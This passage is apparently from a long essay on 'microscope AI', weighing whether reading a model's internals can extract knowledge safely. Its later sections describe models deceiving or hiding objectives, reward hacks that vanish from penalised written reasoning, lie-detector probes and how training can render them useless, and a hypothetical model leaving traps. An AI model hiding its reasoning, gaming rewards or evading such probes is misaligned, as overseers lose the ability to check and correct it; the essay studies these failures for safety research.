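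Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts' neurons on each pass, but left untouched the one expert that processes every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that a reader can concentrate on the few activations that matter. However, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that counting the untouched expert raises the share of neurons left active from 7.8% to about 18%.

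They then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. At one second per neuron, a person would need about 79 hours to inspect the neurons for a single token in the largest model.

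In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a fellow at Anthropic, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the neuron's function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,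 Part 2*, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, which is similar to Google DeepMind's result for SAEs.

Several researchers thought the October essay claimed too much. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their objections from a report in MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thinks it applies the word "readable" too broadly.

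Potts does not reject interpretability research as a whole. A year earlier, Potts (2025) argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are deterministic systems that people designed and built.

Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons that someone can describe, while Hilton's 0.01% is the share of the computation that people can explain. Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for how much of a computation has been explained. The two figures could both be roughly right. Similarly, someone with a dictionary might define 90% of the words in a foreign contract and still not know who owes what to whom. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

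For microscope AI, the descriptions have some value even without a full account of the computation. A biologist could investigate an unfamiliar protein pattern that a neuron responds to without knowing how the model uses the pattern. But a superhuman way of reasoning would probably involve many neurons working together, and researchers are not close to explaining such computations completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by taking them apart, but has shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety within 18 months.

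The dispute also concerns only a language model's neurons, which sit in blocks that read from a running list of activations and add their results to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack many overlapping concepts into the running list but not into the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. The 320 "neurons" that Simon and Zou scored in each layer of ESM-2 were entries in the running list. Their poor match with biological concepts is therefore no evidence against Cammarata's view of neurons, and SAEs may still be necessary for the running list even if he is right.

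### An accurate reading of a mistake

A reading that is perfectly faithful to the model can still be wrong about the world, because the model may have learned an error. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case in which a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. The model was simple enough for anyone to read, so there was no doubt that it used this rule.

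The rule also described the data correctly. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below average. Someone who took the rule for a medical discovery would have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The records did contain useful knowledge about how well intensive care works, but nobody could have extracted it from the model without knowing how the hospitals treated patients with asthma.

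Intervening on the model would not have helped. Deleting the asthma rule would have changed the predictions, but that would have confirmed only that the model used the rule. High accuracy is also limited protection, since an artefact improves predictions wherever it is present. For example, if white blood cells burst in the tube at different rates for Alzheimer's patients and controls at one hospital, a model that detects the burst cells will score well there. A better check is to switch the feature off and see how accuracy changes on data from other hospitals. If the feature improves accuracy only at the original hospital, it probably reflects that hospital's procedures.

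Sometimes the model never contained the mechanism, as with the planetary-orbit models and the cell models. A researcher who expects to find the mechanism may still find a feature that resembles it.

### Chance findings among thousands of features

There are so many unlabelled features that some will match any outcome by chance. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, 50 of which are truly related to a disease, and a researcher compares all 10,000 with the diagnoses of 100 people. The researcher keeps every feature whose association would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose also that the test detects 90% of real associations.

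About 498 of the 9,950 irrelevant features (5%) pass, as do 45 of the 50 real ones. So about 543 features pass, and more than nine in ten of them are irrelevant. The researcher can then test those features on another 100 people and require an association in the same direction, which an irrelevant feature shows only 2.5% of the time.

| Stage | Real features | Irrelevant features | Share that are real |
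|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| After the first group | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| After a second group | 41 | 12 | 77% |
| After a third group | 36 | 0.3 | 99% |

Looking only at the most striking feature doesn't avoid the problem. Among $m$ irrelevant and independent features measured on $n$ people, the strongest correlation with the outcome will typically be about

$$r\approx\tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),\qquad 2m\,\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)=0.69$$

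where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 10,000 features and 100 people, $z$ is about 4 and $r$ is about 0.38. In many medical studies, a correlation of 0.38 between a new measurement and a disease would count as a notable result, and here it comes from nothing at all.

The same formula gives about 0.39 for the Alzheimer's study, which had 2,478 measurements and 81 people. The true figure is lower because the measurements overlap heavily, but even 100 independent candidates would give about 0.30. This is why the 25 new people, though only a small group, provided better evidence than any analysis of the original 81.

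Researchers can also run far more comparisons than they report. Someone who tries three layers, two sizes of SAE and five seeds has examined 30 sets of features, and may describe only the set that gave the best result. A stricter significance threshold can correct for this if the researcher counts every comparison. Testing the result on new data can show whether it was due to chance, even if nobody kept count. But an artefact caused by the type of blood collection tube can reappear in every new group of patients whose samples were collected in the same type.

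### Do concepts become alien?

The gap between label and feature may grow as models improve. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve he used to draw of how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Concepts become crisper as models approach human ability, and beyond that level they stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger added that the final decline in interpretability might only reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a person with AI assistance might still understand the models.

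The best recent test is *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained SAEs on six image models and showed people what activates each feature, using nine photographs with heat maps and one synthetic picture. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis covered 377 participants.

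| Model | Trained on | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

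The four foundation models were harder to understand than ViT-B, the older kind of model closest to them in size. Colin and colleagues suggest that these models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would fit the right-hand end of Olah's curve.

A simpler explanation, though, is that ViT-B was trained to sort images into categories that people had chosen, which would favour features that people recognise. The foundation models were trained without such categories. Their features also tended to cover large, scattered parts of an image, and models with more concentrated features were much easier to understand. DINOv3, whose training encourages concentrated features, is among the most capable of the six and scored far better than DINOv2, which suggests that the training method matters at least as much as ability.

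Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between how readable a model is and how well it performs. But they compared only six models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 in size to count as significant. The correlations between readability and image-classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial decline in readability as accuracy rises.

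Cammarata's work concerns the left-hand side of the curve. He trained his improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found it broadly readable at all of them. The small versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but not muddled ones. If that holds more widely, Olah's dip came from flaws in the early architectures, not from a lack of capacity. Neither study used models that far surpass people at their task, as AlphaZero does at chess, so the alien end of the curve remains mostly conjecture.

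People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score of the six and the least agreement between its descriptions. A person's confidence in the name they give a feature is therefore weak evidence that the name is right.

Even a proper test of understanding can be too easy. Earlier studies showed people images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the strong examples with nearly uninformative ones. Participants should have dropped to chance, 50%, but for one model they still chose correctly 60% of the time, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples.

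### New words for machine concepts

If no existing word fits a feature, people could coin one. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, the 2025 paper that treats AlphaZero's concepts as alien but learnable. They argue that a good word must have a useful level of detail. A list of 16,384 activations is too specific to discuss, and "good positional play" is too vague to teach anyone something new.

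They tested the idea by adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request had the intended effect. One such word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers to the same request more varied.

These words carried ideas from people to the model, and microscope AI needs to carry them the other way. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues took a step in that direction by asking the model what its new words meant. They then replaced each word in a request with its definition to see whether the effect was the same. Some definitions worked even though they contained terms that seem unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these terms machine-only synonyms. They show that a label can work for the model and still mislead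 a person about the feature it describes.

Asking the model for a definition is also querying it. People can avoid that by learning a word from examples, as they learn most words. The best example so far is the tumour adipose feature, which pathologists learned from sample patches. Naming it also let other researchers discover that the name was slightly wrong, since the dangerous sign seems to be tumour cells touching fat, not just lying near it.

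## Whether inspection avoids being deceived

The misreadings in the previous section were honest mistakes, but people in AI safety also worry about models that mislead their readers because training rewarded misleading outputs. Some of them have argued that inspection avoids this problem because nobody trains a model's internals to please a reader.

If users rate confident, flattering answers above true ones, training a chatbot to earn high ratings pushes it towards flattery. Nobody rates the activations of a protein model such as ESM-2. Training shaped them only to help predict hidden amino acids, and a false picture of proteins would have made those predictions worse.

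### The argument from consequences

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gave the argument its general form in the 2019 discussion under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He argued that the important safety feature of microscope AI is that the model doesn't predict the effects of its outputs. Manipulation means choosing an output for its effect on somebody, so a model that doesn't predict those effects can't manipulate anyone. Agents can't have this feature, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its motors will do to the floor. A question-answering system may or may not have it. Hubinger calls a model with a similar property myopic, meaning that it picks its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences.

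A commenter called Gurkenglas went further, arguing that a system that answers questions needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". Another commenter, Ofer, objected that a microscope also needs training, so it has incentives too, such as guessing the next word of a text. Ofer thought the difference lay only in how people use the finished model, and doesn't make the training safe.

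Ofer's objection is a good one, and Byrnes accepted much of it. He thought it was an open question whether any training procedure could safely produce a model with an intelligent picture of the world. He half-jokingly suggested training the model on encrypted data in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging up the computer to inspect it. He added that an ambitious model might still leave traps on the hard drive. Gurkenglas suggested telling the model almost nothing about humanity, so that it could not tailor an attack to people. Byrnes replied that such a model would be much less useful because it could not, for example, explain the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

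Byrnes's argument works best for the scientific models in the earlier sections. The knot network and ESM-2 contain nothing about the people who study them, so they can't choose an output for its effect on those people. But language models are trained on text that covers persuasion, scientific fraud and AI safety research. A model that only predicts text may have no use for this knowledge when it chooses a word. However, companies usually then train their models on people's ratings and on success at long tasks, where the reward depends on an output's consequences. Someone who inspects a finished assistant therefore can't rely on the argument.

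### Checking that a model performs no optimisation

Hubinger's version of the proposal has a stricter safeguard. Before anyone extracts knowledge from the model, people use interpretability tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, meaning it does not search through possible actions or plans for the one that best achieves some goal. If they find any optimisation, they stop.

Hubinger doubts that this line can be drawn cleanly. A good model of the world has to predict what people and companies will do, and they often do what best serves their goals. A model that predicts grandmasters' chess moves, for example, can learn some moves as habits, but to predict a strong reply in a position nobody has seen, it probably has to compare possible replies and find a good one. It would then be running a search inside a prediction task. Hubinger sees three options. People could give up on such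 questions, make sure the model estimates the answers without optimising, or find some other way to make them safe.

AlphaZero fails the test because it searches for winning moves. But its search covers only the chessboard, so nobody fears that it will manipulate the grandmasters who study it. A rule against all optimisation therefore excludes some harmless models that are worth reading. The risk of deception depends on whether a model optimises its effect on people. This criterion is closer to Byrnes's condition but probably harder to check.

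Even if the distinction is sound, the tools have to detect optimisation before the model can hide it. Hubinger mentions that Olah compares such checks to a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot, because people can discard a bad model and train another. But developers who keep retraining until a model passes may end up with an optimiser that the check missed. Suppose the check catches 90% of optimising models and never flags a harmless one. If half of all training runs produce an optimiser, then out of 100 models, 50 harmless ones and 5 optimisers pass, so a model that passes has a 9% chance of being an optimiser. If 95% of runs produce one, then 5 harmless models pass along with 9 or 10 optimisers, and the chance is about 66%.

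### Could perfect prediction be hostile?

One argument suggests that a model could contain hostile reasoning even if people trained it only to predict, and trained it perfectly. Hubinger credits it to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives each one a weight that depends on its length:

$$P(x)\;\propto\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of }p\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

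Here $x$ is the data and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. This weighting, called the universal prior, is a precise version of the advice to prefer simple explanations. If two programs fit all the data so far and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of those universes. They could work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions by consulting this predictor, and they might want to influence those decisions. So they would arrange for their universe to output the right data for long enough that the predictor relies on it, and then output a false prediction at a moment that mattered to them. If their program is shorter than the correct explanation of the data, the ideal predictor makes the same false prediction.

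The argument is strange but not obviously wrong. It matters little in practice for now, because no computer can run the ideal predictor. A real network has limited computation for each prediction and can't simulate a universe to make it. Hubinger says that approximations which run in a reasonable time could be completely fine, and that the check for optimisation would catch the problem if that check worked. The argument still supports the narrower point that good predictions don't by themselves prove that a model is harmless inside.

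### The diamond in the vault

Even a harmless model may contain information that people can't reliably get out of it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difficulty with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks and defences to protect a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

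To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. So people might train a second part, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to turn those activations into answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

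| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Still there | Still there |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Diamond | Gone | Still there |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, since people would label the third one wrongly. The two reporters score identically on those two rows, so nothing guarantees that training will produce the honest one. If labelers occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter because it reproduces them.

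Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. A system that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true behaves just like an honest one wherever the evaluators are right, so feedback on behaviour can't distinguish the two. The result also applies to systems that only answer questions. It doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a system produces its answers.

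The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal for detecting a human simulator. A human simulator must contain a model of how people think, so a second model could try to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. Success would suggest that the reporter is a human simulator. But an honest reporter also has to know how people use words, so the second model might succeed on it too.

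Microscope AI is intended to work without a reporter by having people read the predictor directly, so they have to do the translation themselves. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that has no single item for "where the diamond is" and instead records what is at every point in space. That predictor is easy to translate, but nobody knows how to translate one that divides up the world in an unfamiliar way. Training a probe to help brings back the original problem, because a probe is a very small reporter. A "truth" probe is trained on statements that people have labelled true or false, and for all of these, the truth matches what well-informed people believe. The two differ only for knowledge that humans lack, which is the knowledge people hope to get from microscope AI.

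### Looking for truth without labels

A method that needed no labels would avoid the problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed one that relies on logic instead. They take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of them is true. They run both through a language model, record the activations, and subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from one and the average for all the "No" texts from the other, so that the words themselves don't give the two apart. Then they train a probe to assign each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising

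$$L=\big[\,p^+-(1-p^-)\,\big]^2+\min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from satisfying the first by answering 0.5 to everything. For $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the loss is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. For two answers of 0.5 it is 0.25, and for a confident, consistent pair such as 1 and 0 it is zero. Burns and colleagues call the method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

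They tested CCS on ten sets of questions. The next table gives averages for five language models and excludes a sixth that had been trained on most of the test material.

| Method | Accuracy | Variation between question wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

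So CCS beat the models' answers by 4 points, about a quarter of the way to what labels could achieve. It was impressive that it worked at all, since the probe never received a correct answer. (The loss doesn't determine which of the two sides means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice scored better.)

The test most relevant to deception placed several wrongly answered questions before each new one, to encourage the model to keep giving wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently still carried the right answer when the output was wrong. But the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the result rests largely on UnifiedQA. That model was also copying errors from its context, which is much less demanding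 than deceiving somebody for a purpose.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proved that the logic behind CCS does not single out truth, because any property that divides the questions into two groups can achieve a perfect score. Suppose half the questions contain the word "banana". A probe could set $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for those questions, and the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and each is either 0 or 1, so the loss is zero, even though the probe detects only whether a question contains "banana".

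The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so the team ran experiments. They asked a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting values had not.

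Real texts seldom end in a random word, but they often contain someone's opinion. In the next experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review and attributed it to an expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't give Alice's answer for the text being classified. It showed her sorting other texts by topic, correctly except for those about companies, which she always mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods that ignore logical consistency mostly gave the right answer here, though they had failed the two earlier tests.

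Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs at all. In the version with a stated opinion, a probe could succeed by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. They still expect better methods to have similar trouble, because representing the beliefs of many different people, such as conspiracy theorists, physicists and medieval monks, helps a language model predict their text. Each group's beliefs are roughly self-consistent, so adding more rules of logic would not let a probe identify the model's own.

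*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to the step that subtracts averages. This step removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the word "Yes" or "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The paper proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This could remove the effect of an irrelevant word like "banana", but it would not help much in telling the model's beliefs from Alice's if both have the same structure.

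Probes trained on labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. The difficulty was finding those answers without labels, which would also be necessary for superhuman knowledge because no labels exist for it.

### Lie detectors

Most later work went back to using labels and had a more limited goal. A deception probe is designed to detect when a language model's output conflicts with what the model represents as true, not to find out what is true. Detecting such conflicts would also help people check a model before trusting anything they read from its internals.

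In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat, and it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered this too weak to serve as a robust defence. When deception is rare, most of the answers such a probe flags would be honest. If 100 out of a million answers were deceptive, it would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged answers would be deceptive.

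How well the probes work also depends heavily on the kind of lie. *Liars' Bench* (2025), a large collection of lies by language models, found that existing detectors consistently miss some types, especially when the transcript alone can't show whether the model lied, which is when people most need to inspect the internals. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, and reports failures on role-play and a reliance on spurious correlations. All eight probes were linear and differed mainly in their training examples. Several that their developers presented as deception detectors had in effect learned to detect false statements, which are not always deceptive, as when an actor says that the Earth is flat.

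There are two main responses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for targeting probes at particular kinds of deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether linear probes are too simple by comparing them with more complex ones. One of its controls is a new probe trained on half of a test set and tested on the other half. If the new probe succeeds where an old one failed, the activations contain a sign of that kind of lie, and the old probe used the wrong direction. A developer can't run this control on a type of deception that nobody has caught.

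The most encouraging recent report is *Telling FIBS* (2026), which finds that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that the model never puts into words. The probes read six layers, from about a third of the way through the model to near the end, and were trained on transcripts with labelled falsehoods. The language model stayed fixed during this training, so it could not adapt to the probes.

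### Models with a planted secret

Researchers plant secrets in models because they can't measure how well inspection uncovers a secret unless they know what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

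This result is not clear evidence for inspection, because the three successful teams also had the model's training data, and they used searches of that data and behavioural tests as well as sparse autoencoders. With so few teams, the pattern could also be luck. If one team out of four was bound to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a 25% chance it would be the one with the least access.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Cywiński and colleagues, compares inspection with querying more directly. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One family answered in ways that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess each secret with help from either the model's outputs or readings of its internals. Both kinds of help beat simple questioning in many cases, but in most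 settings the best methods used outputs. So querying can still work when a model hides what it knows, and inspection is not automatically better.

Planted secrets are easier to recognise than the superhuman knowledge microscope AI is meant to extract. An auditor who sees a feature for "woman" immediately understands it. The researchers also trained these models to give false denials, but not to keep the information out of their activations, and real concealment might work differently.

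*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses secrets that the researchers did not plant, in Chinese language models that are censored on some topics but may still have learned the facts. For the probes, the researchers tried ten pairs of instructions that told a model to be honest or deceptive, and they tried every layer of each model. The method assumes that a model obeying an instruction to lie resembles one withholding a fact because of its training. That assumption may be wrong, for the same reason that role-play causes errors in other probes.

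### When the reading becomes part of training

Byrnes added the condition that people should build the interface for reading a model themselves rather than let it arise from the training objective. If a model is rewarded for how its internals look, training will shape those internals to earn reward, as it shapes the model's answers.

There is good evidence of this effect from models' written reasoning, the notes that many language models produce before they answer. These notes are text, not activations, but people read them for much the same purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, outside any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The shortcuts here are reward hacks, which earn a good grade without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*,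 quotes the results:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4%.

Someone who read the reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine at the start of training and more than one in three by the end. If the reasoning had been the only evidence, the training would have looked like a success. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the rise in missed hacks. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why.

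The evidence only partly applies to activations. Some models have considerable control over their written reasoning (Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than any other current model), but nobody has shown that they control their activations to the same degree. Training can still change a model's activations even if the model can't control them, because it adjusts the weights that produce them.

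The river network shows how little has to change. Its season probe gives the autumn day a probability of 0.73. Suppose somebody adds a penalty for a high probe score, hoping to make the network ignore the season. Training could shrink the second unit to a tenth of its size and multiply its contribution to the forecast by ten:

$$h_2=\max\big(0,\;0.1\,(x_1-x_2)\big),\qquad y=2h_1+10h_2$$

Every forecast stays the same, but the autumn activations are now $(3,\,0.2)$ and the probe's score falls to 0.31. The probe has stopped working even though the network uses the same information as before. A new probe would easily find the season again, so developers can guard against this by keeping some probes out of training and using them only for checks. They must also avoid choosing between models based on those checks too often, because selection has the same effect as training, only more slowly.

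A sufficiently capable model might also learn to disguise its internals without any such pressure, and no current method could rule that out.

### When another model words the reading

Deception can also return after the inspection, when a language model puts the findings into words. Other AI models wrote the descriptions of features in ESM-2 and the ESM Atlas, and the explanations of variants in ClinVar. The protein and DNA models could not have misled anyone on purpose. But the models that wrote the descriptions had learned from human text, and companies usually train such models on people's ratings too, so relying on their descriptions carries all the risks of querying.

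There is no evidence that any of these descriptions were deceptive, and researchers can partly check them. A describer that invented a meaning would usually fail a test like Simon and Zou's on new proteins. However, the test measures only whether the description predicts which inputs activate the feature, so a describer could leave out the important part and still score well. In a language model, for example, "formal emails about schedules" might predict a feature's activity quite well even if the feature tracks whether a supervisor will read the message.

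Gurkenglas suggested in 2019 that the model interpreting the microscope should examine it from a randomly chosen perspective, so that nothing inside the microscope could be tailored to mislead that particular interpreter. Researchers could also have several unrelated models describe each feature and investigate the disagreements, although models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

The surest protection is for people to look at the inputs that activate a feature and name it themselves, as the pathologists did with the tumour patches. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 1,365 hours, or eight months of full-time work, to name the 16,384 features behind the ESM Atlas.

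## Whether inspection can compete with asking

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah himself thought in 2019 that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, meaning good and cheap enough that people would choose them over agents. He kept some hope, since nobody has to build agents. Machine-learning researchers might come to value understanding more than benchmark scores, and Olah had founded a journal, Distill, to publish work aimed at understanding. Or the leading group of AI developers might be far enough ahead to use a slower method for a while, perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe.

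### Why tools tend to become agents

Olah mostly agreed with an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI supplies information and leaves people to decide what to do with it. Gwern expects agents to replace such tools, partly because people are slow. Suppose a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time that each decision takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of the whole process:

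$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the firm's speed. A rival that removes the person has a large advantage.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

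Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because a system that chooses its own measurements needs fewer of them. Suppose a protein stops working at some temperature between 0 and 100°C, and a laboratory can run ten tests. Testing ten evenly spaced temperatures chosen in advance narrows the answer to a range of about 9 degrees. If each test instead splits the remaining range in half, ten tests narrow it to about 0.1 degrees, but a model limited to old records can't choose its tests this way.

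But a person who has inspected the model can also choose the tests. If each test takes a week and the person needs an hour to pick the next test, $h$ is about 0.006, and removing the person would speed up the work by only 0.6%. So Gwern's argument, which is strong for trading, is much weaker for slow laboratory science.

### A few large decisions or millions of small ones

Hubinger splits competitiveness into two questions. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system without losing that lead. For microscope AI, he expected that such a team could train the predictor, but the resources needed to extract what it learned would depend on the tools. The second is whether the finished product does what people want AI for. With microscope AI, the product is a better-informed person, who can't supply a robot's fine motor control and is too expensive to use for small,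 routine decisions. But if people mainly want AI for big decisions, such as running a company or directing research, Hubinger thought the approach had a good chance of being competitive.

Suppose a company spends $2 million on extracting knowledge from a model, and uses that knowledge either to choose 20 drugs for clinical trials or to screen 10 million card payments. Suppose also that an agent would add 10% more value to each decision than an informed person, and that it costs almost nothing to run.

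| | 20 drug choices | 10 million payments |
|---|---|---|
| Value the knowledge adds per decision | $1,000,000 | $0.50 |
| Cost of a person's time per decision | $10,000 | $0.50 |
| Net gain with an informed person | $17.8 million | −$2 million |
| Net gain with an agent | $22 million | $5.5 million |

For the payments, one minute of a clerk's time uses up the whole gain. For the drugs, the company gives up $4.2 million by avoiding the agent. That would be worth it if the agent carried a 1% risk of a disaster costing more than $420 million. But if most of that cost fell on other people, a company that counted only its own losses would still choose the agent.

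The payments column is probably too pessimistic because, as Hubinger points out, people could also use their new knowledge to build other, safer systems. If the company could express what it learned as a simple rule, like the dark-matter formula, an ordinary program could apply the rule to every payment, and the net gain would be about $3 million.

### Answers that a computer can check

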